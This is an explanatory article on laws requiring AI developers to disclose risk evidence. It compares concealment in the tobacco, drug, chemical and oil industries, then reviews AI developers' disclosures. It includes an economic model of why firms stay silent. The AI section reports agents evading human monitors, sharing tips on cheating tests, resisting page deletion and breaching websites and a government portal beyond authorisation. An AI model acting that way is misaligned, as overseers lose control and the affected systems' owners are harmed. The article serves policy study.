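# Mandatory disclosure of AI risk evidence: rules to stop developers concealing what they know

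## How other industries hid evidence of harm

Mandatory disclosure of AI risk evidence means legal rules that require AI developers to tell regulators, independent experts or the public what they know about the dangers of their systems. Concealment is a much older problem than AI. A company usually runs most of the tests on its own product, hears about accidents first and decides who sees the results, and it stands to lose money if the results are bad. Makers of cigarettes, prescription drugs, industrial chemicals and fossil fuels were all in that position. Some hid or distorted what they knew for decades, and lawsuits have since exposed enough of their files for outsiders to reconstruct how they did it.

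Risk evidence consists of the test results, incident records, internal analyses and staff observations that bear on whether an AI system could cause serious harm. Examples include a test in which a model gives workable instructions for growing a dangerous virus and an engineer's note that a model switched off the software monitoring it. Most of this evidence is held by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. (Each law defines this group differently, usually by the computing power used in training and sometimes by revenue.) *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, concluded that these companies hold the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks.

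The public sees part of this evidence in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, usually issued when the model is released. Some laws call it a transparency report. A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and manages severe risks across all its models. Frameworks share some elements, such as a procedure for updating them, but they vary a good deal. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to particular fields of use.

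Outsiders have a harder time finding evidence of harm from technology products than they did with cigarettes. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 by interviewing hospital patients, and they needed nothing from the tobacco companies. But technology companies often own the only data that could establish a harm. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) compares this to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and they had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

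### Four families of tactics

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to classify the ways a company can keep evidence of risk from being acted on. It groups these information-management tactics into four families.

Some tactics affect the *generation* of information. The company influences what research takes place and how, for example by leaving an awkward question unstudied or choosing a method unlikely to detect the harm. Other tactics affect *visibility*, meaning who inside and outside the company sees a result that already exists. A company can also influence the *perceived credibility* of evidence, so that people who see it doubt it, or trust weaker evidence on the other side. Finally, a company can avoid or limit its own *acknowledgement* of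 a risk, for instance by taking the position that a worrying result is not the kind of thing it has to report.

One company can use all four at once, and the cigarette makers did. They are the best-documented case, and their campaign began with credibility.

### Casting doubt on the evidence: cigarettes after 1953

In December 1953 the presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide how to answer growing public alarm about smoking and cancer. CNNMoney (2006) reported that Judge Gladys Kessler, who tried the US government's case against the industry half a century later, traced the start of the conspiracy to that meeting.

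In *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed Kessler's judgment, described evidence that the companies jointly hired a public relations firm and that each agreed not to seek an advantage by implying that its own cigarettes were less risky than a rival's. Without that agreement, a company with a better filter would have had an obvious commercial reason to talk about the dangers of its rivals' cigarettes.

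On January 4, 1954, cigarette companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the United States. They claimed that there was no proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer, that cigarettes were not injurious to health, and that more research was needed. The industry held this "open question" position for more than forty years.

*Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the Department of Justice's brief opposing the companies' appeal to the Supreme Court, quotes Kessler's finding that the companies had already documented a large number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke when the Frank Statement ran. Over the following decades, their own research went further than anything available to health authorities, and internally they treated it as fact that smoking causes disease. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the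 companies presented the link between smoking and disease as an open question to give smokers "a psychological crutch" for continuing to smoke. British American Tobacco said an international industry committee aimed to throw up "a smoke screen" around research on smoking and disease. The companies spent more than $600 million on the Tobacco Institute, which spoke publicly for the industry for four decades.

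Cigarette makers also hid what they knew about so-called light cigarettes. By the late 1960s and early 1970s, they understood that people who switched to low-tar brands took more puffs, inhaled more deeply and covered the ventilation holes with their fingers to get a certain dose of nicotine. This also increased their tar intake. The companies still sold these brands to worried smokers as less harmful. When Judge Kessler ruled in 2006, Ed Sweda, an anti-tobacco lawyer, said that roughly 80% of American smokers smoked light cigarettes.

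The evidence for this is strong by the standards of corporate history. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits, and Kessler made more than 4,000 separate findings of fact. The companies argued, among other things, that the promises in the Frank Statement had been sincere when they made them. Kessler found that they had run a racketeering enterprise to defraud smokers, but that the government had failed to prove they had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. On appeal, their lawyer told the judges that the companies were not challenging any of the factual findings, and in 2009 the D.C. Circuit largely affirmed the judgment.

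Honest scientists also call for more research when the data are thin. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that in debates about AI regulation such calls often serve as a pretext for delay, and draws a parallel with tobacco and fossil fuels. The parallel is a fair warning, but the wording of a public statement cannot show whether the speaker is sincere. The Frank Statement was fraudulent because the advertisement differed from what the companies' own files showed, and nobody could measure that difference without the files.

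The danger of smoking became public decades before the tobacco companies' deception did, and by a different route. Outside epidemiologists established the danger in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General endorsed their conclusion in 1964. The first federal warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous" to health. Bommasani and colleagues note that the companies had lobbied for this single line over a stronger warning. Proof of what the companies had known came only in 1994, when a source calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The first studies of internal industry documents followed in 1995, and lawsuits then forced the release of much larger archives. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with the states, at a cost of $200 billion to $240 billion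 over the first 25 years.

### Steering the research: lawyers' projects and the 16 Cities Study

In the Frank Statement, the industry also promised to fund objective research by scientists "of unimpeachable integrity". This promise led to the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave the companies a role in producing the science as well as disputing it.

Company lawyers directed part of the funding through the Council and through accounts they controlled, and they picked projects likely to yield favourable results or friendly witnesses. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), one of the first document studies, was published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and drew on the leaked Brown & Williamson papers and on material from Congress and a former British American Tobacco officer. It found that scientific merit had played little role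 in the choice of external projects, contrary to what the industry had told the public about its review process. Internally, the companies called the research they were buying "marketable science", but they cited its findings as the work of disinterested researchers.

When attention turned to second-hand smoke in the 1970s, the tobacco industry repeated the same steps, according to a European Environment Agency review. The appeals court described internal documents in which the companies this time also treated their own research as risky, because the results might go against them. They set up a Center for Indoor Air Research to fund and coordinate the work while appearing independent.

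The 16 Cities Study, which measured people's exposure to second-hand smoke at home and at work, shows clearly how a sponsor can shape a result without inventing any data. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, a later analysis based on industry documents, found that the study was conceived specifically to prevent rules against smoking in workplaces. R.J. Reynolds was extensively involved in designing and running it, but no publication or presentation of the results clearly disclosed this. The decisive step was pooling workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not. If half the offices in a sample ban smoking and have almost no smoke in the air, the average exposure across all the offices is little more than half the exposure in those that allow smoking. The pooled figure let the industry claim that workplaces exposed people to little smoke compared with homes,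 but another presentation of the same data showed significant exposure at work.

Even if every measurement in such a study was correct, readers of the published article needed to know who planned it, what other groupings the researchers could have used and what the sponsor wanted from it to judge the study. Only the internal documents contained that information. The 1998 settlement required the industry to dissolve the Council, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, and Kessler's judgment later barred the companies from rebuilding them in another form.

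### Keeping results out of sight: Study 329

Drug companies run most of the trials that decide whether a medicine reaches the market, and until the mid-2000s they were largely free to choose which ones to publish. SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, made the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. In 1994 it began Study 329, a trial in which 275 adolescents with major depression took a placebo, paroxetine or an older antidepressant for eight weeks. Paroxetine did no better than the placebo on either of the main outcomes the investigators had set in advance, and a second trial in adolescents, Study 377, also failed.

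In October 1998, company staff wrote an internal paper on how to limit the commercial damage from the two trials. They thought it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work in this age group. They planned to publish a full article on Study 329 and not to publish Study 377.

The article, published in 2001 in a leading journal of child psychiatry, described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective in adolescents, a conclusion that relied on other measures, on which the drug looked better. The company published Study 329 in a misleading form and withheld other evidence, though the trial is often remembered as one it buried. When New York's attorney general sued GSK in June 2004, the complaint listed at least five paroxetine trials in children and adolescents, of which the company had published one. A doctor who read the 2001 article carefully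 might have spotted its weaknesses but could not have known about the unpublished trials.

British regulators warned against paroxetine for under-18s in June 2003, after GSK gave them fuller data. Early in 2004 a Canadian medical journal reported on the leaked 1998 paper. GSK settled the New York case that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to federal charges that included promoting paroxetine for patients under 18. In 2015 independent researchers with access to the underlying data from Study 329 published a reanalysis in the *BMJ*. They found that paroxetine had not been effective in the trial and had increased harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. A public register that lists every trial before it starts counters this form of concealment fairly directly, since Study 377 would have been on the list whether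 or not anyone published it.

Judge Kessler also found that employees and lawyers of the tobacco companies had destroyed documents and suppressed research. According to the Department of Justice, she ruled during the case, in July 2004, that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had violated her order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $250,000 for each of them, $2.75 million in all.

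### Not telling the regulator: DuPont and PFOA

The chemical industry is the case closest to current AI law because companies already had a duty to disclose. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment.

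DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical that hardly breaks down in nature, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont of a study in which PFOA appeared to cause eye defects in rat fetuses. DuPont tested the blood of women at the plant who were pregnant or had recently given birth, and found that PFOA had passed from at least one mother to her child. In 1984 it found the chemical in tap water from communities near the plant. It reported neither finding to the EPA at the time.

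The EPA learned of them through a farmer's lawsuit. Wilbur Tennant, whose cattle were dying beside a stream that ran from a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained DuPont's internal files through the court's disclosure process, and in March 2001 he sent the EPA a long letter with the documents attached. The agency filed a complaint against DuPont in 2004 for failure to report. DuPont maintained that the law had not required it to report the information. In December 2005 it settled for $16.5 million, then the largest administrative penalty in the agency's history, without admitting liability.

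Knowledge of the harm itself came even later. A separate settlement with local residents paid for a health study of about 69,000 people. In 2011 and 2012, the three epidemiologists who led it reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 1981, DuPont had only a rat study, a handful of blood samples and some early signs, which is roughly what risk evidence looks like before anyone has done the decisive research.

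The statute's weak point was that it let the company decide first what counted as a substantial risk, and the regulator could not review a decision it did not know about. An AI law that requires reports of "serious" incidents or "material" risks leaves the same decision to the developer, unless it also lists specific facts that must be reported however the developer interprets them.

Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette manufacturers, broke with the others in the 1990s. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and cooperated with the federal and state governments against its competitors. Kessler concluded that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy and imposed no injunction on it. Joint concealment depends on every company staying silent, so a legal reward for the first to leave can end it.

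### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's record on global warming is mainly one of public statements that departed from internal findings, rather than of hidden data. From the late 1970s its scientists modelled how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet. In a comparison with later temperatures, published in *Science* in 2023, between 63% and 83% of their projections were judged accurate, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the projections agreed with independent academic work. In public the company went on describing such projections as speculative. Its scientists published some of their research in journals, so determined outsiders could have found the science, but they could not see how seriously the company took it.

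The industry's trade association also played down risks it had been warned about. In 1968 a report that the American Petroleum Institute (API) had commissioned from the Stanford Research Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and described a 25% rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic. John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer, later told the API's internal task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that, in 1980, the API published a booklet that promoted the expansion of fossil fuels and played down the climate risk. Journalists at *InsideClimate News* and the *Los Angeles Times* brought Exxon's internal research to wide attention in 2015, and lawsuits followed.

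### From the old cases to rules for AI

We can learn little from these histories about how common concealment is, because they cover companies that were caught, usually through a lawsuit. Few people would read a history of companies that disclosed bad results promptly. Bommasani and colleagues also say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies, since many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. Such public commitments are weak evidence either way. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company as proof that the tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments did not work. The companies promoted the agreements anyway, to head off binding regulation and win credibility with officials.

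Another objection is that AI companies constantly talk about danger. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that most twentieth-century businesses spread doubt about harm, whereas AI companies do the reverse and fill public debate with potential future risks. He is right about this difference, and it makes outright denial less likely in AI, but it has little effect on the other three families of tactics. A chief executive can speak freely about what a future system might do to humanity while the company withholds a particular test result on the model it sells today.

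The old cases show how slowly evidence of harm emerges when companies don't have to disclose it. Proof of what the companies knew took about forty years to surface for cigarettes, twenty for PFOA and six for paroxetine. In each case it came out through a leak, a lawsuit or both, after a great many people had smoked the cigarettes, drunk the contaminated water or taken the pills. Disclosure rules are meant to get the same information out sooner and with less dependence on luck.

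Ezell and Bucknall group the available rules into seven categories. Improving scientific oversight means outside scrutiny of how a company designs and reports its studies, which would have caught the pooled averages of the 16 Cities Study. Altering liability and immunity rules changes what a company stands to lose by learning of a danger or admitting it. Externalising risk assessments gives testing to people the developer does not control. Limiting confidentiality protections reduces how much safety information a company can keep secret. Protecting those who report risk information covers employees who now leak documents at their own risk. Mandating experimentation requires a company to run tests it might prefer to skip. Unlike most of the others, expanding legal privileges would protect some secrecy, by letting a company keep some candid safety analyses out of court so that fear of a lawsuit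 does not stop its staff from writing them down. Tobacco lawyers used privilege to hide research, so any new privilege for AI developers would need narrow limits.

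## What AI developers have disclosed and withheld

AI developers have used some of the same tactics as the older industries, on a smaller scale and, so far, for much less time. In 2025 and 2026 some of them published safety reports late, kept quiet about incidents and advertised a misleading test result. They also published a fair amount of bad news about their own systems.

Some facts in these cases are established, because the company admitted them or anyone can check the dates. Others are allegations in lawsuits, and the rest are inferences from server logs, timing or the accounts of unnamed employees.

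### Late and missing system cards

A developer can limit what the public sees of its test results by releasing a model without its safety report, or system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. The card had little detail and did not mention Google's own safety framework. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no card, saying it was not a frontier model.

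These delays are established, but we can't tell from them whether any of the companies had a bad result to hide. All three releases came before January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) began to require such reports from frontier developers. Since then, critics have argued more about whether developers follow their own frameworks. For example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised, which OpenAI disputed.

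### Incidents that outsiders reported first

The best-documented case of nondisclosure involves AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. From May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. They made more than 15,000 edits and used the pages as a message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August, and Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) made the case public on 4 September.

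OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had done this, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The hijacking and OpenAI's public silence about it are therefore established. It is a fairly strong inference that the company had known for weeks. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it had, and the researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses looked at the site (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). OpenAI did not say when it had found out.

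Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. If that is right, OpenAI limited how much evidence was produced as well as how visible it was. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI may have told a regulator about the wiki before it told the public. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI, but would not say when it received it. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague in Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of any incidents similar to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI had refused to answer.

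Volunteers then searched for more, and within a week they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds were small, many had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company.

The Australian government waited longer to learn of a breach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into four government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles the dates from press reports and OpenAI's account. The breach began on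 18 June. OpenAI noticed it in mid-August, while reviewing old test activity after the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible.

The gap was 84 days. For about two months of that time, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, but it then knew for almost four weeks before telling the agency. OpenAI said it had wanted to give a complete account and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency did not respond especially quickly either. It read the email on 11 September, alerted Australia's signals intelligence agency four days later and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

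### A flattering benchmark result

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The score belonged to a variant that Meta had tuned for conversation but did not release. The released version later ranked far lower. Hiscott (2025) wrote in *Smokescreen* that Meta "may have gamed" the benchmark. That caution is reasonable. Meta did advertise the score of a model it hadn't released, but an intention to deceive is only an inference, and Meta's small print had described the entry as an experimental chat version.

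This case concerns perceived credibility. As in the 16 Cities Study, the number was genuine, but readers needed to know where it came from. Little was at stake for safety because the leaderboard measures which answers people prefer. The same substitution in a test for dangerous capabilities would matter much more, because a developer could test a cautious variant and sell a less cautious one.

### Meta's research on harm to young people

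It is hard to document a company preventing awkward evidence from being produced, because a study that nobody runs leaves no results to leak. The nearest case in the technology industry is Project Mercury, an internal Meta study that US school districts suing Meta and other platforms described in a court filing made public in November 2025. In the 2020 study, Meta and the survey company Nielsen found that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result, and that an employee compared this silence to the tobacco industry's.

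Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. This objection has some merit because the participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. However, a flawed first study is usually a reason to run a better one. The allegation concerns both whether evidence is produced and whether outsiders can see it, and it resembles the tobacco cases more closely than any allegation yet made about a frontier AI model.

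Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube also argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that by October Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. A settlement of that size suggests that Meta saw a serious risk of losing, but it does not prove the school districts' claims about Project Mercury.

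### What the states allege against OpenAI

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the first such suit by a US state. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the dangers of ChatGPT, according to an Associated Press story carried by Action News Jax. In its complaint, the state also accuses the company of concealing serious risks, playing down dangerous errors and falsely assuring users that the product was safe. The complaint cites two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes.

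OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged both men to seek support, that it had cooperated with the police and that it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards. This reply defends the product but does not address whether managers overrode or buried warnings from staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. This restriction makes Florida's claim somewhat easier to believe, but it is not evidence that any particular warning existed.

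On 14 October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and did not adequately tell them about risks it knew of, in breach of consumer protection law (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some users plan violence. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values.

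According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

All of these claims are allegations, and the public has so far seen mainly the states' side of these newer cases. Judge Kessler, by contrast, could weigh the cigarette companies' own files. To show that OpenAI knew of a risk, the states will probably need its internal documents, which they can seek through discovery, the court process that brought the PFOA papers to light.

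### What companies admit to investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must describe their main risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so researchers can compare which risks many companies acknowledge. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In 845 cases, the company named that type of risk both before and after the incident. In 99 it named the risk only afterwards, in 7 only before, and in 950, about half, neither before nor after.

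Even when companies named the risk, they often described it as a danger to themselves. For incidents involving the safety of the AI system itself, 245 of the 383 disclosures mentioned only harm to the company, such as fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. That is partly what the SEC requires, since investors want to know what could cost them money. A gap in a filing therefore does not prove that a company hid something it knew. The study also excluded about three-quarters of the incidents collected, because no company involved in them files with the SEC.

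### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of openness. It scores each company on 100 questions about what it discloses: 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern what happens after release, including misuse, security incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports about their own practices. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

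| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by seven companies, public sources for six; revised questions |

IBM scored highest in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

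Part of the fall in scores from 58 to 41 comes from the method. Scores rose in 2024 largely because companies could publish new information in the reports they sent in, and in 2025 the researchers made several questions harder. Other changes are harder to attribute to the method. The share of contacted companies that agreed to send in a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Scores also fell by very different amounts among companies facing the same new questions. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

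On risk evidence, Wan and colleagues found that companies run many tests on their flagship models but often explain too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. The total score is an imprecise measure of how much risk evidence a company withholds, because a company loses points for not disclosing its water use as well as for not disclosing a security incident.

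### Does the comparison with tobacco fit?

There is a good case that AI developers differ from the cigarette companies of 1954, which made no comparable disclosures. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also let outside investigators examine what had happened, within limits that it set. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then publicised further incidents in which their agents had acted without authorisation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 53 did not require them to do so. System cards and release notes also contain unfavourable results. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, it disclosed that the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's had.

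On 16 September, twelve days after the Reuters story about the wiki incident, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for reporting cases in which a model does not do what people intend. It also released six reports on misalignment it had seen over the previous six months. In the days between, OpenAI had defended itself by saying that the wiki incident was similar to cases it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting them. It was right that there was no standard, but nothing had prevented it from reporting the incident without one. These disclosures count against the idea that AI developers hide everything they can, but they are weaker evidence that developers disclose promptly or completely.

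Developers have sometimes disclosed a model's successes before its problems. In a July 2026 post, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour by an internal model that its existing tests had not caught. It had announced the same model's success on a famous mathematical problem about two months earlier. OpenAI may not have known about the unwanted behaviour then, and only its internal records could show whether it did.

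Kayser-Bril, who writes for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives talk up danger because it serves them. He says that in 2023, when European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, talk of human extinction drew attention away from discrimination and deepfakes and made the companies look like the only people able to control what they had built. He notes that even the nuclear industry, which has real catastrophes to worry about, always played them down. He has little evidence about motive and offers his explanation partly as a guess, and many executives may simply believe what they say.

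The companies that have warned about AI's dangers have not been unusually open. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the best-known statement on extinction risk in May 2023, but both companies scored in the middle of the Transparency Index two and a half years later. A general warning does a developer little harm because it applies to every competitor as well, while a specific finding about a model on sale can drive away customers or bring a lawsuit.

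The tobacco comparison fits badly where it implies decades of coordinated denial. Nobody has produced evidence that AI developers made an agreement like the one cigarette companies made at the Plaza Hotel, and the known delays lasted weeks or months. The cases look more like GSK's handling of paroxetine, where the company published some results and held back others. But the delays seem short partly because of which cases outsiders could find. The agents on the German wiki left thousands of messages on a public website, and the Australian breach involved another organisation's computers. A worrying result from a developer's internal test leaves no trace outside the company and could stay hidden for much longer.

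## Why firms stay silent, and how a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company can hide a bad test result most easily when nobody outside knows it ran the test. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. They first showed that, under certain conditions, companies would reveal almost everything without any disclosure law. They later explained why companies often stay silent anyway, and why a company that must publish whatever it finds may decide to test less.

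### When silence gives a firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If a box has no label, a sensible buyer assumes that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have truthfully written "at least three" and charged more. In the same way, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague and so reveals the true number.

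Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose there are many AI developers, each with a safety score between 0 and 1, and every score is equally likely. Customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If all developers stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 would publish its score so that customers would pay it more. Customers would realise that the developers still silent were all below 0.5 and assume an average of 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

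Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. The party might be a salesman facing a customer or a company facing its regulator. If the decision-maker can detect that something is missing, the best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anyone who withholds information has very bad news. On this argument, a duty to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

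The argument holds only if disclosure is truthful and costs the firm nothing, and if the audience knows the firm has the evidence and draws the right conclusion from its silence. None of these conditions fully holds for AI developers.

Outsiders can check some claims much more easily than others. Grossman contrasted a claim about a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model is safe is more like the doctor's.

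Disclosure can also hurt the developer, since a detailed safety report may help competitors copy a model or show criminals which safeguards are weak. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, gives the standard result that firms disclose only when their news is good enough to outweigh such a loss. If scores are evenly spread, the cut-off is twice the loss. For example, if publishing loses a developer 0.1 on the same scale, one scoring 0.2 is left with 0.1, which is also the average score of the developers below it. Every developer below 0.2 therefore stays silent, even though customers know they have results.

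People also trust silence more than they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held private information and chose whether to show it to another. The informed players showed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they received repeated feedback. The public gets little feedback of this kind about AI, because a hidden test result may never come out.

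### Hiding among firms that have not tested

Risk evidence most often fails the last condition, which is that outsiders know the evidence exists. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988) analysed one answer in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. When managers disclose nothing, investors cannot tell whether the managers have no information or are withholding bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent and appear uninformed.

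In the example of the safety scores, suppose now that each developer has tested its model with probability p. A developer that has not tested has nothing to publish and no way to prove that it has not tested. A developer that has tested compares its score with what customers assume about silent developers, and publishes if its score is higher. At the cut-off score, x*, the two are equal, so x* must be the average score of everyone who stays silent. That group includes untested developers, whose average is 1/2, and tested developers below the cut-off, whose average is x*/2:

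x* = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × x* × x*/2] / [(1 − p) + p × x*]

The solution is:

x* = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If p is 0.75, x* is 1/3. Out of 100 developers, 25 have not tested, and their average score would be 1/2. Of the 75 that have tested, 25 score below 1/3, with an average of 1/6, and stay silent. The 50 silent developers therefore average 1/3. A developer that scored 0.3 does better by staying silent, and one that scored 0.4 does better by publishing. Customers can't tell the worst third of the tested developers from the untested ones. This leaves the untested developers worse off, because customers value their models at 1/3 instead of 1/2.

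| Developers that have tested | Score below which they stay silent | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, silence looks worse, so a smaller share of tested developers stay silent. But even when 99% of developers have tested, about one in eleven of those that tested still hides its result.

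Outsiders' confidence that a developer has run a test varies a good deal. When a developer releases a major model, outsiders can be fairly confident that it ran the tests it promised in its safety framework, so a missing system card should count heavily against it. They have much less idea what a developer has learned about a model it uses only internally, and doctors were in the same position with GSK's unpublished Study 377. Silence also looks less like a sign of bad results when there is a plausible reason for having nothing to publish. OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model had this effect on the missing system card, whether or not the explanation was a good one.

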